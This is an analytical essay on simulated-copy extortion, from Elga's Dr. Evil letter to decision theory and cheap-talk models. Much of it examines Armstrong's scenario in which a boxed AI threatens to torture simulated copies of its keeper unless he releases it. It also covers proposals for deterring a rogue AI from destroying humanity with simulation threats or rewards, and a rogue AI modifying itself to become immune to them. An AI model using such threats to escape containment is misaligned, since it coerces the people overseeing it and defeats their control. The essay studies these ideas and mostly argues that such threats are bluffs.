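# Bluffing about simulated copies: why threateners claim to run simulations, and how far to believe them

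## The threat to hurt simulated copies, and what its maker may be lying about

A simulated-copy threat is a kind of extortion. The *threatener* tells the *target* that it is running simulated copies of the target, that the target may be one of them, and that any copy who refuses a demand will suffer. The *original* is the target outside any simulation, and a *copy* is a simulated person whose experience the target could not tell from its own. The target cannot check this claim, and the threatener can make it with almost no effort, whether or not it is true. The idea comes from philosophy, where it helped to motivate a principle about belief, and it reached discussions of artificial intelligence a few years later.

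The philosopher Adam Elga presented this threat as a story in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to launch a bomb that would destroy the Earth, when the Philosophy Defense Force sends him a letter. It opens "Dear Sir" and apologizes that its purpose prevents the senders from using a name. The force writes that it has just made a duplicate of Dr. Evil, called Dup, and put him in a replica of the battlestation, where his experiences are at every moment indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's. Dup is reading the same letter. If within ten minutes he does whatever corresponds to deactivating the station and surrendering, the force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him.

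Even a villain with no sympathy for copies has reason to fear this threat, because if he refuses, he may be the one tortured. Elga has Dr. Evil object that he is the real Dr. Evil, safe in his station, and that only the duplicate would suffer. But Dup has the same memories and the same confidence, so he can make the same objection, and he would be wrong. If Dr. Evil is sure that two people are having exactly this experience, and that one of them is mistaken about who he is, he can't tell from the experience which one he is.

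The letter makes Dr. Evil doubt a *self-locating belief*, a belief about which person one is or what time it is now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* borrows an example from the philosopher John Perry: a professor knows all morning that the department meeting starts at noon, but gets up only when he comes to believe that it starts *now*. Similarly, Dr. Evil may know everything about the moon, the laboratory and the two men and still not know which man he is.

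Beliefs of this kind come in degrees. A *credence* is a degree of belief expressed as a number from 0 to 1, and Elga's principle of indifference supplies the number here: when N copies and one original exist in the same world and share the same experience, each of those N + 1 positions deserves equal credence, so the chance of being a copy is N/(N + 1). With one duplicate that is a half; with nine it is 0.9. (Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, rejects the principle, while Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, find it reasonable and Elga's proof of it circular.)

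Stuart Armstrong moved the threat into a computer laboratory in *The AI in a box boxes you*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 2 February 2010. Dave keeps a "boxed" AI, which can talk to him through a text terminal but cannot act on the world unless he releases it. After he turns down its arguments, it threatens to create several million conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years. This alone would sway only a keeper who cares about copies. The AI then adds that it will start every copy in Dave's situation of five minutes ago, take it through the same conversation, and torture only those that decide against release. Finally, it asks Dave how certain he is that he is outside the box.

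Dave cannot conclude from the AI's use of the future tense that no copies exist yet and that he is therefore not one. A copy living through a replay of the conversation hears the same words. Elga treats uncertainty about what time it is in the same way as uncertainty about who one is. In his example, a man locked in the trunk of his car will wake twice in the night, and the second time he will not remember the first. When he wakes at 1:00, he cannot rule out that it is 2:00.

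Elga's conclusion that Dr. Evil should surrender also depends on an explicit assumption that Dr. Evil knows the force "never issues false or misleading messages". This is fair in a paper about how to divide belief between two men who both certainly exist. Armstrong left open whether his AI was truthful, and added a note inviting readers to also consider an AI that they know, from its design, to be trustworthy.

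Without the assumption, Dr. Evil has a letter from someone who would profit if he believed it, and he cannot use the principle of indifference to judge whether it is true. The principle covers only positions within a single possible world. Elga calls a stronger version of it absurd. That version would require people to give equal credence to being themselves, as things are, and to being a brain in a vat that feels the same in some other possible world. The letter is true in one possible world and a hoax in another, and Dup does not exist in the hoax world. To divide his credence between the two worlds, Dr. Evil needs ordinary evidence, such as who sends letters like this and how many of those senders are telling the truth.

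### Three statements in one claim

The *claim* has three parts: that the threatener can simulate the target, that it is doing so, and that it will hurt the copies who refuse. Carrying out the harm after a refusal is *follow-through*. The claim is a *genuine threat* if all three parts are true and a *bluff* if any of them is false. The parts are not quite independent, since a threatener who cannot simulate anyone is not doing so.

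A human target has most reason to doubt the threatener's ability to make the copies. A copy's experience would have to match the target's closely enough to pass any check the target could think of, including a check of its own memories. Armstrong's AI would have to rebuild all this from typed conversation and whatever else it knows. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) discusses equally close simulations in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it foresees that the player will take that box and leave a second one. The paper calls the difficulties of simulating a person's thoughts that closely "almost-certainly insurmountable", then assumes them away to study what would follow. It also remarks that a simulation good enough to leave someone unsure whether he is the simulated one could hardly be a poor predictor of what he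 will do. A threatener with the ability it claims should therefore have a good idea in advance of how the target will answer.

In the Newcomb case, the simulated player will be terminated whatever he chooses, so the paper has to assume that he wishes the real player well before his choice can matter to him. The extortionist doesn't need this assumption, because the threatened harm gives the simulated target its own reason to care what it chooses.

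A human target may also doubt the threat on philosophical grounds, because simulated minds may have no experiences. If they have none, anyone who feels something can conclude that he is the original. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) notes this response and connects it with the dispute over functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays and not by what it is made of. A threatener that wrongly accepts functionalism may run programs that it sincerely believes are suffering people. By the definition above, its claim is then a bluff, even though it isn't lying.

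An AI target is in a weaker position. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* points out that an AI agent running inside a simulation does not differ in any important physical way from the same agent running on the same computer outside one. It perceives its surroundings only through a stream of bits, which whoever runs the simulation can in principle make identical to the real one. The agent could know nearly everything about the world, including that simulations of it are running, and still not know whether it is in one. So if the threatener can obtain a copy of the target's software, the threatener's ability to simulate it is no longer the weak point of the claim, and the main doubts concern the other two parts.

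In the retort Elga writes for him, Dr. Evil already grants that the force can create duplicates and asks only why he should care. We know that the force has made Dup and will torture him only because the example stipulates that the force is honest. A threatener that could run a simulation but hasn't can send the same letter, word for word, and save the computation. A few readers of Armstrong's post suspected the AI of bluffing in this way, though more doubted that it could copy Dave at all.

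The threatener may also be lying about whether it would follow through. If the copies exist and some of them refuse, hurting them uses some of the threatener's resources and cannot undo the refusal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) observes that a blackmailer may not be credible either when it promises to punish those who refuse or when it promises to leave alone those who comply. The paper suggests that an AI could address this by publicly changing its own goals, so that others come to regard it as honest when it blackmails. That would be hard to do convincingly through a text terminal.

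The promise to spare those who give in is easy to overlook because it is usually implicit, though it is explicit in the force's letter. If the threatener means to torture every copy regardless, surrendering does not help a copy. The target should consider the difference between what happens to a copy that refuses and what happens to one that complies.

### The credence at which giving in pays

The target now has to estimate how likely the claim is to be genuine, and decide how to compare the harm of giving in to a bluff with the harm of defying a genuine threat.

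Bayes' rule supplies the credence. It tells one how to revise a credence on receiving evidence, by comparing how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true with how likely it would be otherwise. Let the *prior share*, *p*, be the proportion of possible threateners whose claim would be genuine, before the target has heard anything. Let the *credence in the claim*, *q*, be the target's credence, having heard the claim, that it is genuine. Take 1,000 possible threateners, of whom 10 could make the claim truthfully, so that *p* is 0.01. Suppose that all 10 make it, and that of the other 990 one in ten makes it anyway, which is 99 bluffers. The target hears the claim from 109 threateners in all, and 10 of them mean it:

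*q* = (1 × 0.01) / (1 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 0.01 / 0.109 ≈ 0.092

Hearing the claim has multiplied the target's credence by about nine, entirely because 891 threateners who could have bluffed kept quiet.

From *q* it is a short step to the chance of being a copy. If a bluffer runs no copies, the target can be a copy only when the claim is genuine, and then with probability N/(N + 1). The chance of being a copy is therefore *q* × N/(N + 1). With a single copy, as in Dr. Evil's case, that is half of *q*. With Armstrong's millions it is so close to *q* that the difference does not matter. (Philosophers disagree about whether the possibility of being one of many copies should itself push *q* upwards. The sum above takes *q* as already settled.)

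Now the costs. Let *c* be what giving in costs the original: the battlestation, say. A copy who gives in loses nothing by it, since the station it shuts down is a replica. Let *h* be the harm that a copy suffers for refusing and would escape by complying. The original who refuses suffers nothing. So each choice costs something in only one of the two positions the target might be in, and if *s* is the credence in being a copy, the expected losses are:

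- giving in: (1 − *s*) × *c*
- refusing: *s* × *h*

Refusing has the larger expected loss when *s* × *h* is greater than (1 − *s*) × *c*, which rearranges to *s* > *c*/(*c* + *h*). This is the textbook rule of choosing the action with the smallest expected loss. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* applies it to a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient who may be ill. The threshold there has the same form, with the harm of treating a healthy person replacing *c* and the benefit of treating a sick one replacing *h*.

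If what the original would give up is worth 1 and the harm is worth 9, the threshold is 1/10, and the target should give in once it thinks there is more than a 0.1 chance that it is a copy. If the original would give up 99 to save a copy from a harm of 1, the threshold is 99/100. When N is large the chance of being a copy is practically *q*, so the same two figures serve as thresholds for believing the claim. This is the *compliance threshold*, *q\**, the value of *q* above which giving in has the smaller expected loss:

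*q\** = *c*/(*c* + *h*)

When N is small, the target needs more confidence that the threat is genuine before giving in. With one copy, *c* = 1 and *h* = 9, it needs a *q* above 0.2, because even a genuine threat leaves it an even chance of being the original. A threat that the target fully believes succeeds only if N × *h* is greater than *c*, so with *c* = 99 and *h* = 1 there would have to be at least a hundred copies. In Dr. Evil's case N is 1, so the condition is just that he dreads the torture more than he values his plans. Elga has him reason in those terms, and Azhar and colleagues attach the same condition when they agree that he ought to surrender.

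The formula fails for one kind of bluff, in which the threatener runs the copies but does not intend to hurt them. Suppose that if there are any copies, there are very many, and that the target gives 0.08 to the claim being genuine, 0.42 to the copies being real and the threat of harm empty, and 0.5 to there being no copies. If surrendering loses 1 and being hurt loses 9, refusing has an expected loss of 0.08 × 9 = 0.72. Giving in has an expected loss of only 0.5, because half the time the target is a copy with nothing to surrender. The target should therefore comply, although its *q* of 0.08 is below the threshold of 0.1. The extra copies lower the expected loss from giving in without raising the expected loss from refusing. The simple formula is right when the bluffer runs no copies, which is also the bluff that takes the fewest resources.

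For that bluffer, the earlier example is close to the point where the target should give in. The target might have heard from any of 109 threateners, 99 of them bluffers, so *q* was 0.092, and with losses of 1 and 9 it should refuse. With 89 bluffers instead of 99, *q* would have been 10/99, or about 0.101, and the target should have given in.

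## Why the threatener gains the same whether or not it runs the simulations

With a prior share of 0.01, and one in ten of the other threateners bluffing, the target was already close to giving in. So it matters a good deal whether 0.01 is a sensible figure, and that depends on how many of the threateners who could simulate the target would do so. Running the simulations is what economists call a *hidden action*, a choice that the other party cannot observe.

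Only the original can give the threatener what it wants, because a copy that surrenders shuts down a replica. The original decides based on the threatener's message and what it already knew, and both are the same whether or not any copies exist. Running the copies therefore cannot make the original more likely to give in.

Let *G* be what the threatener gains if the original complies, and *x* the probability that it complies after hearing the claim. From here on, *s* is the cost of running the simulations rather than a credence. Making the claim costs nothing.

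| What the threatener does | Original gives in | Original refuses | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the claim, runs nothing | *G* | 0 | *xG* |
| Makes the claim and runs the copies | *G* − *s* | −*s* | *xG* − *s* |

The second row is lower by *s* in every column. If release is worth 100 to Armstrong's AI, Dave has a one in five chance of giving way, and running the copies lowers the AI's payoff by 5, then the AI expects to gain 20 if it only makes the claim and 15 if it also runs the copies. If Dave is more frightened, and so more likely to give way, both figures rise but the gap stays at 5. Cheaper computing narrows the gap, but running the copies still never yields more than the claim alone.

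One reader of Armstrong's post replied to the AI that the real keeper can't check whether millions of simulated keepers are in pain, so the AI might as well just say they are. The reader concluded that he was probably outside the box, and that if he was inside it, the AI wouldn't bother to torture him.

A target can draw up the same table, conclude that hardly any threateners run the copies, and become less likely to give in. That lowers *x* for threateners who do run them as well as for those who are lying. A threatener with real copies would like to prove that it has them, and if it could, its incentives would change.

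### Carrying out the harm after a refusal

Punishing the copies after a refusal takes more computing time and gains the threatener nothing. Another of Armstrong's readers considered what the AI would do if the keeper declined and walked away. It could spend its limited processing time simulating thousands of years of torture or planning its next attempt, so the reader was "fairly sure this would be a bluff."

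In *Torture and the Commitment Problem*, the economists Baliga and Ely (2016) model the same difficulty in interrogation under torture. They work out what a threat is worth when the person making it would rather not carry it out. An interrogator holds a suspect who may know something useful. In each period the interrogator can demand some of the information, and the suspect either reveals it or is tortured until the period ends. The interrogator would also rather avoid torture, because it is repugnant, may lead to prosecution, and ties up a cell and staff that could be used for another suspect. The interrogator can commit to only one period of torture at a time.

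Suppose the suspect has a 50% chance of being informed. Each period of torture lowers his payoff by 2 and the interrogator's by 1. If he has information, giving it all up raises the interrogator's payoff by 100 and lowers his own by 100. An interrogator that could fully commit to its threats would demand all the information and threaten 50 periods of torture. An informed suspect would then talk at once and an uninformed one would suffer all 50 periods, so the interrogator's expected payoff would be 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = 25. But the interrogator would have to keep torturing a suspect after his silence had shown that he knew nothing.

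Without that commitment, each refusal weakens the threat. If informed suspects confess half the time in the first period, the chance that a silent suspect is informed drops from a half to a third. Further silence lowers it again, until the information the interrogator can still hope for no longer justifies the cost and it stops. An informed suspect can foresee this, which gives him a reason to hold out. Baliga and Ely prove that the number of periods for which the interrogator will torture a silent suspect cannot exceed the largest *k* that satisfies

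(1 − *μ*) × [*t*/(*a* + *t*) + *t*/(2*a* + *t*) + … + *t*/(*ka* + *t*)] ≤ *μ*

where *μ* is the initial probability that the suspect is informed, and *a* and *t* are what a period of torture costs the suspect and the interrogator. With the figures above, *k* is 6. The suspect never faces more than six periods, which would cost him 12, so the interrogator can extract at most 12 of the 100. The value of the information does not appear in the formula, and if it were a million the limit would still be six periods.

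Shorter periods reduce the total torture that the interrogator can credibly threaten, because the limit on the number of periods stays the same. As its decisions become continuous, the value of torture falls to zero. Someone running a simulation is close to that extreme, since they can halt the program at any step. A threat of a thousand subjective years is credible only if the threatener would be willing, at each moment, to keep spending computing power on the next.

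A copy is a worse prospect than any suspect in this model. The interrogator continues while the suspect might still talk, and ends up with a victim from whom it can gain nothing. The threatener is in that position from the start, because it knows that a copy has nothing to give.

The model has a second commitment problem: the suspect fears that confessing will only bring more demands, because an interrogator that gets one answer wants the next. This is less serious for copies, since a copy that has given in has nothing further to yield and sparing it saves the threatener money. The original has more to worry about, because a threatener that has succeeded once has a reason to threaten it again.

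### Threateners with other reasons to run the copies

The table describes a threatener that wants only the original's compliance, acts without being observed and is willing to lie. Some threateners will not fit that description.

A threatener might simulate the target to predict it. Another reader of Armstrong's post pointed out that an AI able to run millions of perfect copies of its keeper could find out by trial and error what to say to him. If this rehearsal raises the chance of compliance from 0.2 to 0.3, and *G* is 100, it is worth 10, while the copies cost 5. Prediction is probably the most common reason to run copies, but it gives the threatener no reason to hurt them, because the rehearsal has served its purpose once the copy answers. A threat to hurt them is then a bluff even though the copies are real, and the simple formula for the compliance threshold fails against that kind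 of bluff. Rehearsal may also show that the target will refuse whatever it hears, in which case the threatener need not send the threat.

A threatener that enjoys the harm needs no further reason to run the copies. Baliga and Ely consider an interrogator that hands the torture to a specialist who enjoys it. The specialist will carry on even with a suspect who certainly knows nothing, so informed suspects have reason to talk. But he also tortures in every period that is not needed for extracting information, and if there is enough time ahead, his employer does worse with him than without him. A copy held by someone like this may gain very little by surrendering. The employer can also dismiss the specialist as soon as the suspect keeps silent, and because torture happens in secret, the suspect cannot count on the specialist staying. A threatener that leaves the punishment to a separate program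 can switch that program off just as secretly.

A threatener could bind itself in advance, say by rewriting its own goals so that it must punish every refusal, and it would then follow through regardless of the resources required. But if the target can't see this commitment, the threatener still expects only *xG*, and must now spend resources on the copies and on every punishment it has committed itself to. It would bind itself secretly only by mistake or for some other purpose, such as impressing a third party that can check. A commitment made for that third party would still bind it when it threatened Dave.

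Reputation gives ordinary extortionists a reason to punish people who refuse, because future victims hear about it. Future victims can't observe harm to simulated copies, because it happens inside the threatener's own machine. To build a reputation, the threatener would have to publish evidence of the harm, and if it could fake that evidence, it would again have no need to do the harm. In many economic models of reputation, a patient player can guarantee itself a minimum payoff by acting like someone who always keeps their word. The interrogator in Baliga and Ely's model has no such guarantee. Its payoff shrinks towards zero as the model's time periods get shorter, however likely the suspect is to be informed.

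A threatener that does not lie cannot use the top row of the table. It has to choose between silence, which yields nothing, and a threat that it will carry out. Suppose again that *G* = 100, *x* = 0.2 and *s* = 5, and that punishing the copies costs 10 if they refuse, which they do whenever the original does. The threat is then worth 20 − 5 − 8 = 7, so the honest threatener makes it. If punishing costs 20, the threat is worth 20 − 5 − 16 = −1, so the honest threatener stays quiet, though a liar would still make the threat.

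Armstrong's AI would find it hard to be honest in this way. One reader pointed out that the AI inside each simulation has to make the same claim to the simulated Dave, but cannot itself be running millions of Daves, or the simulations would nest without end. To make its own claim true, the original AI would therefore have to create millions of AIs that lie. Elga's letter avoids this problem because the force itself writes to both men, and what it writes is true for each of them. Another reader doubted that anyone could know that an AI was trustworthy while it was behaving like this.

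In the last case, the target can read the threatener's policy and so can tell whether it runs the copies. A program that only claims to run them gets nothing from a target that has inspected it. A program that runs them and punishes refusals can expect *xG* − *s* minus the resources used for any punishment, and this total may well be positive. Two AIs that can examine each other's code might be in this position. Dave, at a text terminal, is not, and he may prefer it that way. One commenter asked why anybody would work to verify an opponent's commitment when they would be better off if the opponent could not commit.

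### Promising to simulate a rogue AI

People who want to use simulations against an AI face the same problem. In 2007, on a mailing list devoted to advanced AI, Rolf Nelson imagined that by 2040 people would have built either a friendly AI, which cares about human welfare, or a rogue AI that wants only to calculate some quantity to 400 decimal places and would consume the Earth to do it. Nelson promised publicly that if the friendly AI came first, he would later ask it to recreate the hypothetical rogue AI, with the same beliefs and observations, and run it up to the point of deciding whether to destroy mankind. He would let the recreated AI finish its calculation if it chose to spare mankind, and otherwise shut it down before it finished. A real rogue AI that had read his promise could not be sure whether it was real or simulated.

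In this version the humans are the threateners and the AI is the target. Turchin (2021) describes the proposal in *Message to Any Future AI*, a text meant for AIs to read. He thinks its weak point is that the rogue AI may doubt that Nelson will have access to a friendly AI, that a friendly AI could model the rogue one, or that anyone will build a friendly AI at all. These are doubts about ability, whereas Nelson himself worried about willingness. In a 2012 blog post, *Things that could go wrong (version 2)*, he described a "credibility gap", in which people who had survived the arrival of advanced AI no longer wanted to follow through, or kept a vague promise in some trivial and convenient way. He also allowed for the opposite possibility, that a friendly AI would run the simulations on its own initiative, in which case nobody needs to promise anything now.

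On LessWrong, a commenter replied that the rogue AI could defeat the plan if, before looking at the outside world, it modified itself so that it could not understand such threats. Anyone who later simulated it would find this change already made, so the threat would be useless. Others answered that this fails if the simulators punish the AI regardless. One of them worked out when the AI should modify itself. If it has a 0.99 chance of completing its calculation when it consumes the Earth and a 0.9 chance when it spares it, and a simulated AI that ignores the threat never finishes, then it should modify itself only if it is more than 0.9/0.99, or about 91 percent, sure that it is not in a simulation. An AI that modifies itself without working this out will not respond to the threat, whether or not the threat is genuine.

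David Matolcsi's version replaces most of the punishment with a reward. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) proposes that if humanity succeeds in building an AI that shares its values, it should run many simulations of societies about to build an AI. A simulated AI that takes over but leaves the humans alive and free on their Earth would receive ten real planets. One that doesn't cooperate could expect at best a server to run on. An AI that values all planets equally, and loses one by sparing the Earth, should cooperate if it puts the probability that it is in such a simulation above 1/11, by the same reasoning that gives a compliance threshold of *c*/(*c* + *h*).

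Matolcsi wanted people to commit themselves now because he did not trust his future self. Today he is afraid that an AI will kill everyone he loves, and would gladly give up a small part of the universe to prevent it. A million years after a happy outcome, he and his friends will all be alive, and ten planets will seem like a lot to give up for nothing. Wei Dai, commenting under the post, doubted that anything people do today could bind them then. He compared the commitment to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, which the adult would ignore. Matolcsi answered that an adult probably would spend a hundred-millionth of his money on action figures if he had solemnly promised to as a child. Wei Dai replied that each additional dollar is worth less to a person, but people who want to fill the universe with good things may value the last planet as much as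 the first, so even a tiny fraction would matter to them.

Other commenters thought the commitment was unwise or unnecessary. Buck advised against it because trading with agents one can only simulate might be dangerous, and suggested committing only to think carefully about the scheme later. Ryan Greenblatt thought it mattered only under fairly narrow assumptions. Nate Soares, whose earlier essay Matolcsi was answering, objected to the simulations themselves, arguing that an AI that cared about what happened to each of its instances would see the plan as a threat, and that a sane AI would ignore it. He agreed that survivors might be able to buy mercy with a real payment, and after a long private discussion he conceded that an AI should be willing to accept the offer if the simulations were convincing enough.

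Rewards work well in Baliga and Ely's model, where an interrogator who can only pay for information can get it even with a stream of very small payments. But the interrogator gets information in return for each payment. Matolcsi's survivors get nothing from the simulated AI they reward, because their own Earth is already safe, so they are as tempted to default as an extortionist is to skip the torture. Their advantage over the extortionist is that they need few resources to keep their promise. Matolcsi estimates that even a year's delay in expansion would lose an AI at most a hundred-millionth of the resources within its reach, and he expects that a small number of people could provide the compensation. A few survivors who feel they should keep an old promise would therefore be enough, whereas an extortionist would have to find a similar motive for torturing people.

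### A prior share from the three parts of the claim

Because all three parts of a genuine threat must be true, the prior share is a product of three proportions, each taken among the threateners who passed the one before. Nobody has measured any of them. The figures below are illustrative, and for a human target they are generous to the threatener:

- 0.2 of possible threateners can make copies that the target could not tell from itself
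- 0.2 of those actually run them
- 0.5 of those would hurt the copies that refuse

The prior share is then

*p* = 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.02

Out of 1,000 possible threateners, I estimate that 200 could make the copies, 40 would make them, and 20 would also carry out the harm. The estimate of 200 is generous because simulating a particular person would be so hard. The estimate of 40 is based on one in five of those 200 having a reason to run the copies that the payoff table leaves out. The estimate of 20 is generous because the most ordinary such reason, prediction, gives the threatener no motive to hurt anyone.

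The prior share is a product, so one small factor makes it small. A reader who thinks that only one threatener in a hundred could simulate a human being would get 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.001. If the target is an AI whose software the threatener has already copied, the first factor is close to 1 and the prior share rises to about 0.1. The second and third factors are the same in both cases because they depend on the threatener's incentives.

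## What a free claim can tell the target, and how often it will be false

The target starts from a prior share of 0.02 and must then decide how much the claim should change its credence. In the first worked example, hearing the claim multiplied that credence by about nine, but only because 891 threateners who could have bluffed kept quiet. If the claim is free, they seem to have little reason to keep quiet.

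Economists use the term *cheap talk* for messages that are free to send, don't commit the sender to anything, and can't be checked by the receiver. Such messages can still be informative. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine a company, Rayco, that must give a new employee, Sally, either a demanding job or an undemanding one. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and Rayco thinks the two are equally likely. If Sally would be bored in the undemanding job when her ability is high and miserable in the demanding one when it is low, she can tell Rayco her ability. Rayco should believe her, because the wrong job would hurt her as well as the company.

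Now suppose that the demanding job pays better and that Rayco can't easily monitor performance, so Sally wants it whatever her ability. A less able Sally would also call herself able, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim. In Farrell and Rabin's figures, Rayco gains 1 by placing an able Sally correctly and 3 by placing a less able one correctly, so if Sally is equally likely to be either, it gives her the undemanding job. An able Sally then loses the job that suits her because Rayco can't tell her from a less able one.

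Between these extremes, talk can be partly informative. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender whose wishes depend on the truth but differ somewhat from the receiver's. It shows that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour, the sender divides the possible truths into ranges and reports only which range the truth is in. Suppose that Sally's ability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, that Rayco wants to match the job's demands to her ability, and that she wants the demands to be 0.1 higher. She can't credibly report an exact figure, because she would add 0.1 to it. She can credibly report whether her ability is below or above 0.3, by a condition that *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) derives for this case. Rayco responds to "below" with demands of 0.15 and to "above" with demands of 0.65, the midpoints of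 the two ranges. If her ability is exactly 0.3, she wants demands of 0.4, which is equally far from both. If her ability is lower she prefers 0.15, and if it is higher she prefers 0.65, so she never gains by lying. If she wanted the demands to be 0.25 higher, even this rough report would not be credible.

### Why a free threat leaves the target's decision unchanged

The threatener is like the Sally who wants the demanding job whatever her ability. A threatener with a genuine threat may want compliance more than a bluffer does, since compliance saves it from having to punish anyone. But neither would choose a message that made compliance less likely.

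Suppose one message gets compliance 30% of the time and another gets it 10% of the time. Every threatener will send the first, whether or not it is running copies. So in equilibrium, all the messages that threateners actually send must get compliance equally often.

How often the target complies depends on whether the prior share of genuine threateners is above its compliance threshold. Suppose 20 of 1,000 possible threateners have a genuine threat and the target's threshold is 0.1. However the 1,000 divide among the available messages, including silence, at least one message must come from a group in which 2% or fewer are genuine. A target that hears this message has a credence of at most 0.02 that the threat is genuine, so it refuses. Since every message gets compliance equally often, the target refuses after all of them. If the prior share is above the threshold, at least one message leaves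 the target's credence above the threshold, so it gives in after that message and therefore after all of them. In both cases the target does what it would have done if no threatener could speak.

Wolitzky lists this as a standard case of uninformative cheap talk, in which the sender always wants the receiver to take the same action. This conclusion is about what the target does, so the target's credence can still move a little. If all 1,000 threateners make the claim, *q* stays at 0.02. But since the claim gains them nothing, some of those without a genuine threat may not bother to make it, and *q* then rises, to at most 0.1. If the target gave in even occasionally at that point, the silent threateners would gain by making the claim, so they would start to, and *q* would fall again.

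Talking for longer does not help either, even if Armstrong's AI spends a whole evening elaborating on its simulations and answering Dave's questions. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) analyses a game in which an older player and a younger one exchange free messages before they choose their actions, and every type of older player wants the younger one to be more likely to cooperate. The paper proves that the younger player then behaves the same way whatever the two have said, over any finite number of rounds of messages.

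Common interests make a free claim informative only if they lead the sender to want different things when the facts are different, as Sally does when each job suits one kind of person. If the threatener finds punishment a nuisance, neither side wants the copies to suffer. But this shared interest doesn't make the claim informative, because the threatener wants the target to give in whether or not the copies exist.

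Farrell and Rabin have two tests for statements about what the speaker is going to do. A message is *self-signaling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true, and *self-committing* if the speaker has a reason to do what it said once the listener believes it. When Susan tells Roberto which restaurant she is going to, and both want to eat together, her message passes both tests. A threat to hurt copies fails the first test because the threatener wants the target to believe it whether or not the threatener plans to carry it out. It fails the second because the threatener no longer needs the copies if the target believes the threat and gives in.

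### What a sender with one fixed wish can still gain

A sender who wants the same thing whatever the truth is, such as a salesperson on commission, can sometimes still be informative. In *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) find that such a sender can sometimes gain credibility by making the information that favours it less reliable.

In their main example, a think tank advises a lawmaker who can pass reform 1, pass reform 2 or do nothing. One reform is good and the other bad, and the lawmaker thinks each is equally likely to be the good one. He passes a reform only if he is at least 75% sure it is good. The think tank knows which is good but cares only about the outcome, which is worth 2 to it if reform 2 passes, 1 if reform 1 passes and 0 if neither does. Without advice, the lawmaker passes neither and the think tank gets 0.

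The think tank can't credibly promise to tell the truth, because if the lawmaker believed its recommendations, it would always recommend reform 2. Suppose it recommends reform 2 whenever reform 2 is good, and also a third of the time when reform 1 is good. A recommendation of reform 2 is then correct with probability (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/6) = 3/4, so the lawmaker is indifferent between passing it and doing nothing. If he passes it half the time, recommending it is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1 to the think tank. Recommending reform 1 is also worth 1, because he always passes it when it is recommended, so the think tank is willing to send the two messages in these proportions. It gets 1 instead of 0.

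Lipnowski and Ravid prove a general rule behind this. A sender can reach a given payoff, higher than what it gets without communication, if and only if some way of revealing information would give it at least that payoff even after its least favourable message. The think tank's least favourable message is that reform 1 is the good one, and the lawmaker responds by doing something the think tank likes.

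The worst message a threatener can send is that it has no copies, because the target then refuses. Suppose the threatener imitated the think tank, mixing true and false claims so that each claim raised the target's credence to its threshold of 0.1 and the target complied half the time. Threateners that stayed silent would get nothing, so they would all make the claim, and the target's credence would fall back to 0.02. Lipnowski and Ravid reach the same result for a think tank with a single reform to recommend, where neither the think tank nor the lawmaker can do better than with no information.

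Having more than two possible answers need not help the threatener. Lipnowski and Ravid plot the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief. The think tank's payoff is 1 when the lawmaker is nearly sure of reform 1, 0 in the middle, and 2 when he is nearly sure of reform 2. When there are only two possible truths, filling in the dips in this graph gives the highest payoff the sender can get from cheap talk. *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (Steg, Garashli and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as "Fill up all valleys and look at the skyline." At even odds the lawmaker's belief is in the valley, and filling it raises the think tank's payoff from 0 to 1. A threatener's payoff has no valley, because it is 0 up to the compliance threshold and *G* above it. If the target would surrender a little at a low credence and more at a higher one, the payoff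 rises in steps, so there is still no valley to fill.

The threatener may be able to say something credible about a different question. Wolitzky describes a seller with two products who doesn't care which one the customer buys. The seller can credibly report which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, Armstrong's AI might be equally happy with either of two concessions and know which would be the smaller loss for Dave. It would then have no reason to mislead him about that. If he would lose 0.15 from one and 1.85 from the other, and doesn't know which is which, he expects to lose 1 either way. With a harm of 9, his threshold is then 0.1, and with a prior share of 0.02 he refuses. Once he knows which loss is smaller, his threshold for granting that concession falls to 0.15/9.15, or about 0.016, and he should give in. The AI has gained from free talk, but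 Dave has learned nothing about whether it is simulating him.

### How fragile these equilibria are

The think tank's strategy requires it to lie a third of the time when reform 1 is good and never when reform 2 is good, although it does not care which of them is good. In *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences*, Barton (2024) gives senders small private preferences that the receiver cannot see. A sender who was indifferent now slightly prefers one message and sends it whatever the truth. The messages then depend on the sender's preferences, so the receiver learns nothing about the facts. Barton shows that no informative equilibrium of this kind survives every small disturbance.

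Some of them do survive particular disturbances, especially when the sender's preferences depend slightly on the truth. In Barton's examples, a sender with some sympathy for the receiver, or a mild dislike of lying, can stabilize communication when there are only two possible truths and the equilibrium is simple enough. With more possibilities, sympathy can make things worse. A salesperson who sympathizes with the customer may be unwilling to risk leading him into an expensive mistake, and then no useful communication is left.

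Steg and colleagues assume that the receiver knows the sender's preferences, which can depend slightly on the truth. In the think-tank example, the original theory allows the think tank any payoff from 0 to 1. Only 0 and 1 are robust under Steg and colleagues' definition, which requires an equilibrium to persist for some region of nearby preferences. If it must persist for *all* sufficiently similar preferences, only the payoffs available without communication remain.

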